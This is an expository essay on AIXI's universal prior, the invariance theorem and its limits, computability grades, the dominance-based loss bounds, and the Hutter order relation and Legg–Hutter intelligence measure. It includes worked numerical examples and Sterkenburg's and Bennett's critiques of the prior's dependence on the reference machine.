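# AIXI's universal prior, the intelligence orderings built on it, and a computable prior over a finite language

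## Agents, hypotheses and what a computer can calculate

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it initially knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The agent gives a weight to every environment that a computer program could describe, revises the weights as observations come in, and takes the action with the best prospects under the revised weights. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, places "Universal AI", the theory around AIXI, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

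The whole construction depends on its starting weights, which set how much to believe each hypothesis before seeing any data. Hutter, later joined by his doctoral student Shane Legg, used AIXI's weights to rank agents by intelligence. Michael Timothy Bennett objects that those weights depend on an arbitrary choice of computer, and has proposed different ones that a machine can calculate.

Many philosophers doubt that the first question has an answer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes what he calls the "Bayesian establishment view" that rationality requires coherent beliefs and an orderly way of revising them, but leaves the starting beliefs open. On this view, any choice of starting beliefs will suit some circumstances and fail in others, so there is no universal prior for the programme to find.

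### The cycle of action, observation and reward

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number usually between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far, a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂…. A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the agent's actions so far. The framework does not specify how either one works internally, so the agent could be a program or a person pushing buttons.

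Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, illustrates this with a small game. In each cycle someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar (or nothing) is the reward. If the coins are fair, guessing 1 wins half the time, while guessing 0 or guessing 2 wins a quarter of the time, so the best policy always guesses 1. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 is better. A player who doesn't know the bias has to learn it from the history, which a policy can do because its input is the whole history.

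"Get as much reward as possible" is still too vague to define a best policy. Legg compares an agent that finds a reward of 0.5 immediately and collects it in every cycle with one that explores for 90 cycles at an average of 0.1 and then receives 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 50 and 19. After 1,000 they are 500 and 919. Which agent did better depends on how much later rewards count. The usual way to specify this is discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle i by γ^i, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. In this example, the exploring agent has the higher discounted total when γ exceeds about 0.991.

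Any fixed γ limits how far ahead the agent looks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) notes that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 20 cycles ahead, and that for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. It therefore drops discounting and admits only environments whose rewards never total more than 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) instead allows any list of non-negative discount factors with a finite sum. In both cases, a policy's expected reward in an environment is the probability-weighted average of its total reward (discounted in the second case) over all the histories the two could produce together.

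An agent that knew its environment could find the best policy by search. For each action available now, it would average over the possible observations and rewards, consider the best next action after each of them, and continue in this way to the horizon. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper that introduced AIXI, Hutter acknowledges that this is not new and calls it "the essence of sequential decision theory". His contribution concerns an agent that does not know its environment and therefore needs beliefs about which environment it is in.

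### Prior and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise beliefs. For a hypothesis h and data D,

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before the data, and P(h | D) is the posterior, the probability of h after the data. P(D | h) is the probability that h gives to the data. P(D) is the sum of P(D | h′) × P(h′) over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

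Suppose a coin has two tails, two heads or one of each, and each case has a prior of 1/3. Four tosses all come up heads. The three hypotheses give that outcome probabilities of 0, 1 and 1/16, so their posteriors are 0, 16/17 and 1/17. To predict the fifth toss, Legg weights each hypothesis's prediction by its posterior and adds the results, which gives a probability of 33/34 for another head. This weighted average is called a mixture, and AIXI uses a mixture over environments.

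The thirds in this example are an assumption, and most people would start out far more confident that a coin is ordinary. With a prior of 0.98 for the fair coin and 0.01 for each of the others, the same four heads leave the fair coin at about 0.86. Bayesians usually reply that a reasonable prior stops mattering once there is plenty of data. That is a good reply for passive prediction but a weaker one for an agent that acts, because its choices determine which data it sees. No amount of evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero.

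Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how one divides the possibilities. Legg notes that the hypothesis that a coin is fair gets 1/3 if the alternatives are "biased to heads" and "biased to tails", but 1/2 if the only alternative is "biased". Infinitely many hypotheses can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to more than one, so some hypotheses must get more weight than others.

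The traditional principle for choosing between hypotheses is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest one that fits the data. The numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 fit the rule "odd numbers", which continues with 9. They also fit the formula 2n − 1 + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), which continues with 33. Nearly everyone says 9. Turning that preference for the simpler rule into a prior requires a definition of "simple" that applies to every hypothesis.

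### Program length and the choice of machine

Hutter takes the definition from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed set of rules and unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input includes a description of that machine. A laptop that never broke down or ran out of memory would be equivalent to one. A universal machine's programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and a program's length is its number of bits. The theory generally uses a prefix machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program.

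Let U be one such machine, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves.

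Legg and Hutter extend the same measure to environments. They number all the environments in their class in a fixed list that a program can generate, and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. The universal prior halves an environment's weight with each extra bit of complexity.

All of this mentions a particular machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much that matters. Take a second universal machine V. Since V is universal, some program q makes it imitate U. Put q in front of the shortest program for x on U, and V will output x. So complexity on V exceeds complexity on U by at most the length of q, and the same argument works in the other direction. Hence there is a constant c, depending on the two machines and not on x, such that

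|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

For a string of a billion bits, a translation program of a few thousand bits matters little. For a string of fifty bits, the constant can be larger than anything one wants to measure, and the two machines may completely disagree about which of two strings is simpler. For any string s, however irregular, one can also easily build a machine V on which the program "1" prints s, while "0" followed by p runs p on U. This V is universal and adds only one bit to the shortest program U has for any other string, yet it makes s one of the simplest strings. Legg and Hutter answer that the constant will be small for "reasonable" universal machines. That may well be so, but the theorem does not define "reasonable", and there is no agreed definition.

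The constant is harmless for some purposes. Leike and Hutter recall that a predictor based on program length makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of bits, and that changing the machine alters this limit only by a constant. But they show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

### Three grades of computability

"Not computable" covers several situations, which differ in how much a computer can still do. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) sorts numerical functions by the kind of approximation a program can produce.

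A value is computable if a program can take any desired precision, produce an answer within that precision, and halt. The square root of 2 is an example. Ask for it to within a thousandth, and a program can return 1.414 and stop. (Hutter's own word for this grade is "estimable".)

A value is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising sequence of estimates that converges to it, with no known bound on the remaining error. One example is the probability that a program whose bits come from coin tosses will eventually halt on the reference machine. To estimate it, one can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add 2^−l to a running total whenever a program of length l halts. The total rises towards the right value, but one can never tell how much is still missing, since a program that has run for a million years may still halt. Kolmogorov complexity, K, can only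 be approximated from above, which makes it upper semicomputable. The first estimate is the length of a program that spells the string out in full, and the estimate drops whenever a search finds a shorter program that prints the same string. An even shorter one may still be running, so the current estimate may be too high.

Limit computability is the weakest of the three grades. A program's guesses converge to the right value but may rise and fall on the way, so no single guess can be relied on as an upper or lower bound. For example, let M(x) be the probability that the reference machine, given coin tosses as input, prints something that begins with the string x. M is lower semicomputable, so it can be approximated by estimates that only rise. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1) / M(x). The estimate of this ratio goes up when the estimate of M(x1) rises and down when the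 estimate of M(x) rises. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter classify the ratio as limit computable and neither lower nor upper semicomputable.

Leike and Hutter compare a limit computation to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any time to read off a provisional answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ideal that cannot be approximated cannot guide practical work. This requirement is very weak, since it does not guarantee the quality of the answer at any particular moment. Every computable value is also lower semicomputable, and every lower semicomputable value is also limit computable.

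### Orders and scores

Agents can be ranked by a partial order or by a numerical score. In a partial order, one agent is ranked at least as good as another for some pairs, and other pairs may be left unranked. A numerical score gives each agent a number, so any two agents can be compared.

Hutter illustrates the difference with two environments. In the first, an agent whose first action is 0 receives the maximum reward forever after, and an agent whose first action is 1 never receives any. In the second, these rewards are reversed. Suppose policy A starts with 0 and policy B starts with 1. A does better in the first environment and B does better in the second, so a partial order that requires one policy to be at least as good as the other in every environment leaves them unranked. Scoring them requires weighting the environments. If the first has a weight of 0.7, the second has a weight of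 0.3, and the maximum reward counts as 1, then A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.3. Swapping the weights puts B ahead, so the ranking of A and B depends entirely on the prior.

Hutter expected at best "a partial or total order relation" on systems. His intelligence order relation ranks one policy at least as high as another if, after every possible history, its expected reward under the universal mixture (the weighted average of all the environments) is at least as high. If each policy does better after some history, the relation does not rank them. The Legg–Hutter measure is a policy's expected reward over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. Because it is a single number, it ranks every pair of policies but does not show where each does well or badly. The order relation is Hutter's alone, though people sometimes credit it and the measure to the same source.

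### Chronology

Ray Solomonoff published the idea of a universal prior in 1964, for predicting a sequence of bits. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed program length as a measure of information in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin's work on this subject began to appear in 1966. Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and Sterkenburg credits Leonid Levin with the precise framework, which dates from around 1970. The framework uses semimeasures, which are probability assignments whose total may be less than one. Levin showed that a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

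Hutter's 2000 paper extended Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, to agents that act. It also contains the first statement of the intelligence order relation. Legg and Hutter derived their numerical measure from that relation, publishing a short description in 2005 and the full account in 2007. Legg's 2008 thesis calls the measure an "alternate characterisation" of Hutter's relation.

In 2015 Leike and Hutter published their analysis of AIXI's computability and also showed that some universal priors make AIXI behave very badly. They concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning among several agents, still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but warns that a bad prior can keep it from ever learning to act optimally.

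Bennett's work on the subject starts in 2022 with *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*. His *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) draws a broader conclusion from Leike and Hutter's result, that a claim about the performance of software alone is "subjective" because the performance also depends on whatever interprets the software. He proposes replacing programs with statements in a finite language and preferring the statements that rule out least.

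## The universal prior that AIXI uses

There are two standard ways to build the universal mixture that AIXI plans with. One gives a weight to each environment on a list. The other feeds random bits to the reference machine and uses the probability of each output. In both, each percept (an observation together with its reward) depends on the agent's actions.

### Weights on a list

The first method needs a list of environments that a program can generate. No program can list exactly the environments whose probabilities are computable and add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain why the defective ones get in: each candidate comes from a probabilistic program, and no algorithm can tell which programs compute genuine probability measures. AIXI's class therefore includes every environment ν that a program can approximate from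 below and that satisfies

Σ_e ν(e₁…e_t e ‖ a₁…a_t a) ≤ ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t)

for every history and every next action a. The right-hand side is the probability that the environment returns the percepts e₁…e_t when the agent takes the actions a₁…a_t. For a genuine probability measure the two sides would be equal.

One can interpret the shortfall as the probability that the interaction ends. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent chooses 1 or 2 in each cycle and receives that number as its reward, but each choice of 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2. If the reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^−t, always choosing 1 has an expected value of 1, while always choosing 2 has an expected value of only 2/3, compared with 2 if there were no risk of ending the interaction. Another interpretation is that the shortfall is a defect in a predictor that has stopped producing predictions. Wyeth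 and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death, and Leike and Hutter call the use of semimeasures "primarily a technical trick".

The class is very broad, but it assumes that a program can at least approximate the world's probabilities. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defends a stronger assumption, that the environment is computable, on the grounds that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable. Sterkenburg finds such a claim about nature hard to evaluate.

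Each environment ν gets the weight w_ν = 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of its number on the list. The mixture is

ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) × ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t).

The weights sum to at most one. A sequence of fair coin tosses begins with a given program of length l with probability 2^−l. On a prefix machine, no program is the beginning of another, so the tosses can begin with at most one program, and these probabilities sum to at most one.

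### Random programs

The second method uses a monotone machine, which reads its program from left to right and writes its output from left to right without ever erasing anything. Give the universal machine U the agent's actions, and fill its program tape with coin tosses. The probability that its output begins with the percepts e₁…e_t is

ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ_p 2^−ℓ(p),

where ℓ(p) is the length of p, and the sum runs over the shortest stretches of tape that suffice to produce those percepts.

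Deterministic programs can represent a random environment, such as a fair coin, by reading random bits from the tape. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish two kinds of program on the tape. Some specify their whole output. Others, which they call samplers, begin with the code for a machine that reads the rest of the tape as random bits. Suppose the code for "copy the rest of the tape to the output" is c bits long. The tape begins with that code with probability 2^−c, and the next n bits match a given string of length n with probability 2^−n. The sampler therefore contributes 2^−c times the string's probability under a fair coin.

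The same calculation works for every machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, split each program into a code for some machine T_i and the input that T_i receives. For sequences of bits, the random-program probability then becomes

M(x) = Σ_i 2^−(length of the code for T_i) × λ_i(x),

where λ_i(x) is the probability that T_i, fed with coin tosses, prints something that begins with x. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure is the λ_i of some machine (setting aside its value on the empty string), so M is itself a mixture over the whole class.

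### Equivalent without being equal

On the same machine, the two methods generally give different numbers. The first counts only an environment's shortest code, while the second adds up the weights of all its codes. If an environment has two codes, of 3 and 4 bits, the shorter one alone gives it a weight of 1/8, and both together give it 3/16. Each mixture is still at most a constant times the other. Leike and Hutter call the two definitions "equivalent, but not necessarily equal".

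Two universal predictors whose probabilities for any whole sequence differ by at most a constant factor can still disagree about the next bit. Sterkenburg points out that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

For sequence prediction, Wood and colleagues proved a stronger result about the two families of mixtures. If the first method can use any positive, lower semicomputable weights that sum to at most one, instead of only 2^−K, and the second can use any universal machine, the two methods produce exactly the same set of mixtures (again apart from the empty string). Breaking each weight into powers of two gives the code lengths for a machine that reproduces the mixture. A weight of 3/8, for example, is 1/4 + 1/8, so the environment gets one code of 2 bits and another of 3. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which proposes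 a learning model with unlimited computing power, still takes its definitions from Wood and colleagues' paper.

This means that choosing a machine and choosing weights are the same choice. Specifying the weights directly doesn't help someone who finds the choice of machine arbitrary, because any permitted weights correspond to some machine.

In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg showed that the program tape can be filled from any computable source of random bits, not just a fair coin, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability. For every such source, the universal machines compatible with it yield the same set of mixtures. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter combines this with the result of Wood and colleagues in a "representation theorem", under which biased coins, fair coins and direct weights all define the same set of mixtures.

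### Dominance and the price of ignorance

The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w_ν × ν(x) for every environment ν in the class and every x.

This property is called dominance, and it leads directly to a guarantee about prediction. A standard way to score a probabilistic forecast is logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, a forecast of 1/8 costs three, and complete confidence in the right outcome costs nothing. Losses add up over a sequence, because the probabilities multiply. The extra loss from using the mixture instead of ν is therefore

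−log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ ν(x)) = log₂ (ν(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ −log₂ w_ν.

With the weight 2^−K(ν), the extra loss is at most K(ν) bits in total, however long the sequence.

Take three hypotheses about a sequence of bits: "all ones" with weight 1/4, "alternating" (1010…) with weight 1/8, and "fair coin" with weight 1/16. The sequence begins 111. "All ones" gave this probability 1, "alternating" gave it 0 and "fair coin" gave it 1/8, so the mixture gave it

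1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/16 × 1/8 = 33/128.

The posterior of "all ones" is 1/4 divided by 33/128, or 32/33. The fair coin has the other 1/33, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 32/33 + 1/66 = 65/66. The mixture's loss so far is −log₂(33/128), or about 1.96 bits. "All ones" has lost nothing, and the bound allows an extra loss of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. If the ones continue forever, the loss creeps up towards 2 and never passes it. (About 1.19 of these bits come from the weights adding up to only 7/16. In the full mixture, other environments would hold much of the missing weight.)

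If the sequence had begun 110, only the fair coin would have given it a nonzero probability. The mixture would have given that string a probability of 1/128, for a loss of 7 bits, compared with 3 for the fair coin. The extra 4 bits are the most that a weight of 1/16 allows.

The bound holds on every sequence, whether or not any of the hypotheses is true, so Sterkenburg treats the mixture as a pool of forecasters, each gaining or losing influence according to the probability it gave to the latest outcome. If one of the hypotheses is true, the mixture's predictions also converge to the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bounds the mixture's total expected deviation from a true environment μ by K(μ) ln 2. Because this total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero.

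How long that takes depends on the game. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter describes a dealer with two dice, one with four white faces and two black, the other with the colours reversed. The dealer picks a die for each throw by a fixed rule, perhaps based on the digits of π. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets $5 back if it comes up. A player who knew the rule would win two-thirds of the time and make an average of 33 cents a round. By Hutter's bound, a player who doesn't know the rule but bets with the universal mixture has a positive expected total after at most about 229 × K(μ) rounds. If K(μ) is 10 bits, that is about 2,300 rounds. K(μ), and therefore the number of rounds, could be much larger with a different reference machine.

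Dominance also helps with some environments outside the class. A coin's bias can be any real number in a range, and most real numbers aren't computable. Troiani and Murfet construct a single machine that samples a region of possible biases and keeps narrowing it as it produces more tosses. The machine gives any run of tosses a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of what a standard Bayesian average over all the biases would give. The universal mixture dominates this machine, so the mixture does nearly as well as that average. For an ordinary one-parameter model like this one, the extra loss compared with knowing the true bias is at most about ½ log₂ n bits after n tosses (about 10 bits after a million), plus a term that doesn't grow with n.

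### From prediction to action

AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward under the universal mixture, after every history. Let γ_t be the discount factor for cycle t and Γ_t the sum of the factors from cycle t onwards. The best value obtainable after a history h is

V*(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) × (γ_t r + Γ_{t+1} V*(h a e)) / Γ_t,

where r is the reward in the percept e, and ξ(e | h, a) is the mixture's probability for e after history h and action a. AIXI takes an action that achieves the maximum. This is the search from the previous section, with the mixture in place of a known environment. A best policy exists if rewards are bounded, the discount factors have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. If two actions tie for the maximum, either will do, so strictly speaking the definition covers several policies.

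For any fixed policy, the expected reward under the mixture is the average of the policy's expected rewards in each environment, weighted by the environments' posteriors. The best achievable value under the mixture can be lower than the same weighted average of the best values in each environment, because the agent has to choose one policy without knowing which environment it faces. In the earlier example, where the first action settles all later rewards and the two environments have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, AIXI would expect 0.7, while an agent that knew the environment would get 1 in either case.

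AIXI is therefore optimal in a limited sense. As Genewein and colleagues state, no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, but AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. Its optimality under the prior follows from its definition. Dominance only partly establishes whether AIXI comes to act well in the environment it is actually in.

The part it answers concerns the policy the agent follows. Fix a policy π and a true environment μ in the class. Together they determine the probability of every history, and the mixture's probability for each history is at least w_μ times the true one. By a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962, the mixture's predictions about the entire future then converge to the true ones, with probability one, as the history grows. Since values lie between 0 and 1, two environments that nearly agree about the future under π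 must also nearly agree about the value of π. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that

V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

along the histories that π produces in μ. Here V_ξ^π(h) is the expected reward of π under the mixture after history h, and V_μ^π(h) is its true expected reward. This is on-policy convergence, and it applies to AIXI's own policy as it does to any other.

Nothing comparable holds for actions the agent avoids. Suppose there are two levers. The left one gives a reward of 0.5 in each cycle until the agent first pulls the right one. That pull fixes the reward for its cycle and all later ones at 1 in environment A and at 0 in environment B. These are the only two candidate environments, and their weights are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The expected reward per cycle is 0.4 for pulling the right lever and 0.5 for staying with the left, so the agent pulls left. The left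 lever's reward is the same in both environments, so seeing it doesn't change the weights, and the agent faces the same decision in the next cycle.

If A is the true environment, this agent predicts every percept perfectly and gets half the reward it could have had, forever. Its estimate for the left lever is exactly right. Its estimate for the right lever is 0.4 when the true value is 1, and it will never find out. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI resolves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting "automatically, or rather, implicitly", and here it does: given its beliefs, the agent is right not to explore. But the decision rests entirely on the prior. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the agent would have pulled the right lever in the first cycle. (Some choices of reference machine exploit this weakness to make AIXI behave very badly.)

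### Is simplicity doing any work?

Advocates of the universal prior usually justify it with Occam's razor and a principle they credit to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation consistent with the evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that giving every environment a positive weight respects Epicurus and giving simpler ones larger weights respects Occam, and they call the resulting prior "both intuitively satisfying and completely objective". In more recent work, Troiani and Murfet cite both principles as motivation, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the Solomonoff prior as "an Occam's razor prior".

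The universal prior changes with the reference machine, so "completely objective" is too strong. The link to Epicurus is also looser than it sounds. Sterkenburg traces the link to a 1992 paper by Li and Vitányi, who also connect Epicurus's principle with giving each theory equal probability. The universal prior gives equal probability to programs of the same length, but not to environments.

Sterkenburg's main objection is that the proofs don't use simplicity. The universal predictors' one distinctive virtue is that they converge to the right predictions in every computable environment, and the proof of this needs only dominance, which any positive weights give. Suppose the three-hypothesis example had favoured the less regular hypothesis, with 1/4 for "fair coin" and 1/16 for "all ones". The posterior of "all ones" would still approach 1 as more ones were observed, but more slowly. It would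 be 2/3 after 111, instead of 32/33, and 256/257 after ten ones.

Wood and colleagues provide further support by constructing a semimeasure that dominates every member of the class but isn't a universal mixture under any weights. It has every property the convergence proof requires. They leave open whether being in the narrower class of universal mixtures has any further benefit.

Sterkenburg also uses the representation theorem to argue against interpreting the prior in terms of program length. If a fair coin generates the program's bits, a program of length l has probability 2^−l, so shorter programs get more weight. If the coin instead lands 1 nine times out of ten, the three-bit program 000 has probability 0.001 and the five-bit program 11111 has probability 0.59. Length no longer determines weight, but by the theorem, some universal machine combined with this biased coin gives exactly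 the same mixture. The preference for short programs is therefore a feature of one description of the prior that other descriptions lack.

Hutter has a formal reply. Suppose that someone proposes rival weights that a program of k bits can compute (or approximate from below). If the rival gives an environment a weight of 2^−b, then K for that environment is at most about b + k, because one can describe the environment by giving the program for the weights and then b bits to pick it out. The loss bound under 2^−K is therefore at most about k bits worse than the rival's in any environment. Hutter argues that this makes 2^−K the best choice of weights, up to a constant, among those with short programs. In the paper with the dice game, Hutter calls this "an Occam's razor argument", but the restriction to short programs already assumes a preference for simplicity among weightings in order to justify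 one among environments. The result is still useful to someone who doubts Occam's razor, because it shows that no rival with a short program can do much better in sequence prediction.

The dispute has spread to the study of neural networks. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, who sampled a network's parameters at random and looked at which Boolean functions resulted. Functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly came up far more often, and Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg accepts the finding but doubts that the comparison adds anything. Every computable predictor corresponds to some code that gives short descriptions to the sequences the predictor makes likely, so every computable predictor favours simplicity as measured by its own code. The important questions are which code a predictor corresponds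 to and whether that code suits the data.

Sterkenburg is right about what the convergence proofs require. The weights do affect the size of the loss bound, but in sequence prediction a poor choice of weights adds only a fixed number of bits to it, and the effect on average loss shrinks as predictions accumulate. For AIXI, the effect can be permanent. In the lever example, dominance holds and every prediction is correct, yet the weights determine whether the agent receives 0.5 or 1 for the rest of its existence. An advocate of Occam's razor would have to show that simpler environments should get more weight in cases like this, and neither dominance nor Hutter's bound on prediction loss shows that.

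## Hutter's intelligence order relation and the Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter proposed to compare all policies by the standard that defines AIXI, expected reward under the universal mixture. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls a policy p "more or equally intelligent" than a policy q, and writes p ⪰ q, if

V_ξ^p(h) ≥ V_ξ^q(h) for every history h.

Here V_ξ^p(h) is the expected reward of p under the mixture from the end of h onwards. Hutter does not use discounting in this text, but adds up the rewards from the current cycle to a last cycle, the horizon. (The relation is Definition 5.14 in his 2005 book.)

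### Histories a policy would never produce

"Every history" includes histories that p could not have produced, such as one that begins with action 1 when p always begins with 0. For these histories, Hutter replaces p with a modified policy whose earlier actions agree with the history and whose current and future actions are those of p. The expected reward is always defined because, for any finite history, some program produces exactly its percepts, so the mixture gives that history a positive probability.

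In most of Hutter's equations, a policy is a program that reads only the percepts, since it can work out its own past actions. But it gets those actions wrong when placed in a history containing actions it would not have chosen. Suppose the second action earns a reward only if it repeats the first, and consider a policy that starts with A and then repeats its first action. In a history that starts with B, this policy plays B and earns the reward if it reads the recorded actions, but plays A and earns nothing if it reads only percepts. For AIXI to rank highest after every history, policies must read the whole history. Hutter's initial description of a policy allows this, and AIXI's own formula requires it.

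### Why no policy ranks above AIXI

Let m be the last cycle. In cycle m, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture, so no policy does better after any history of the first m − 1 cycles. In cycle m − 1, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the last two cycles, assuming the best possible choice in cycle m. AIXI will make that choice, so again no policy does better. The same argument applies to each earlier cycle, so AIXI's expected reward is the maximum after every history. Hence AIXI ⪰ p for every policy p.

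The argument needs a fixed end point, but Hutter's definition lets the horizon move as time passes. Suppose an agent always plans for the current cycle and the next. It can stop, for a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, or wait, for a reward of 0.25. Stopping now earns 1 over the two cycles, and waiting once before stopping earns 1.25, so the agent waits. In the next cycle it faces the same choice and waits again. It has then earned 0.5, while its original plan would have earned 1.25. A single fixed list of discount factors, as in Leike and Hutter, avoids this problem.

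The proof does not depend on the mixture being universal. For any other mixture, the agent that plans with it is maximal in the corresponding relation. Maximality is therefore evidence that AIXI is intelligent only if the relation is a good account of intelligence. Hutter recognised this, writing that a proof that ⪰ is "a reliable intelligence order" would prove AIXI universally optimal. He wrote that he believed it to be one, but he did not offer a proof.

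Hutter relied on the relation because the kind of guarantee that works for prediction fails for agents. He describes an environment in which one output is correct and all others earn nothing. If the correct output is an irregular 20-bit code, an agent can only try the 1,048,576 possibilities one after another, and in the worst case it fails more than a million times. By contrast, the number of errors a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence is at most a small multiple of the sequence's complexity, or a few dozen for a sequence as simple as this environment. Hutter points out that no other unbiased agent could do better, so the failures are not a flaw in AIXI.

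### From a relation to a number

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) × V_μ^π.

The sum runs over all computable environments whose rewards never total more than 1, and V_μ^π is the expected total reward of π in μ, counted from the first cycle. The weights 2^−K(μ) are those of the universal prior.

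This weighted sum is the expected reward of π under a universal mixture before anything has happened. In other words, the measure makes the same comparison as the order relation, but only for the empty history. If p ⪰ q, then p scores at least as high as q, and AIXI has the highest score of all. (Strictly, the 2007 formula covers a narrower class of environments than AIXI's mixture does. Leike and Hutter use the same class for both, which makes the match exact.)

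The converse fails. Suppose policies p and q take the same first action, after which the first observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the mixture. Policy p earns 0.9 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1, while q earns 0.5 in both cases. A third policy, r, follows p after a 0 and q after a 1.

| Policy | Expected reward at the start | After observation 0 | After observation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
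| p | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

On the measure, p scores 0.55 and q scores 0.5. The order relation can't rank them, because p does better after a 0 and q does better after a 1. On these histories, it ranks r at least as high as both, because r never does worse than either. AIXI makes the best choice in this way after every possible history.

The single number doesn't distinguish p's uneven record from q's steady one. It also doesn't depend on what a policy would do after histories it never produces. For example, a copy of AIXI could act exactly like the original until the history contains an action AIXI would not have taken, and from then on always take the worst action available. The copy would have the same score as AIXI but rank strictly below it in the order relation. The difference would matter if, say, a faulty motor sometimes carried out the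 wrong action.

### Scores for some simple agents

In return for this loss, we can rank ordinary agents, and Legg and Hutter discuss several. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A simple learner that keeps a table of average rewards, picks the best-looking action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise should score higher than both.

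The table learner can't detect patterns in its own past actions, so it can't learn to alternate in an environment that rewards the agent whenever it switches between "up" and "down". A version that also records the last two cycles can learn this. Neither agent looks further ahead than the next reward. In another environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next cycle. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but both agents will usually rest. Legg and Hutter add a third agent that plans two rewards ahead and climbs.

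These rankings are plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for them informally, without calculating any scores. A longer table also takes longer to fill, so the second agent loses some reward wherever the short table is enough. They decline to guess how humans would score. Much of the brain specialises in information from human senses, and they think a person's score might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms.

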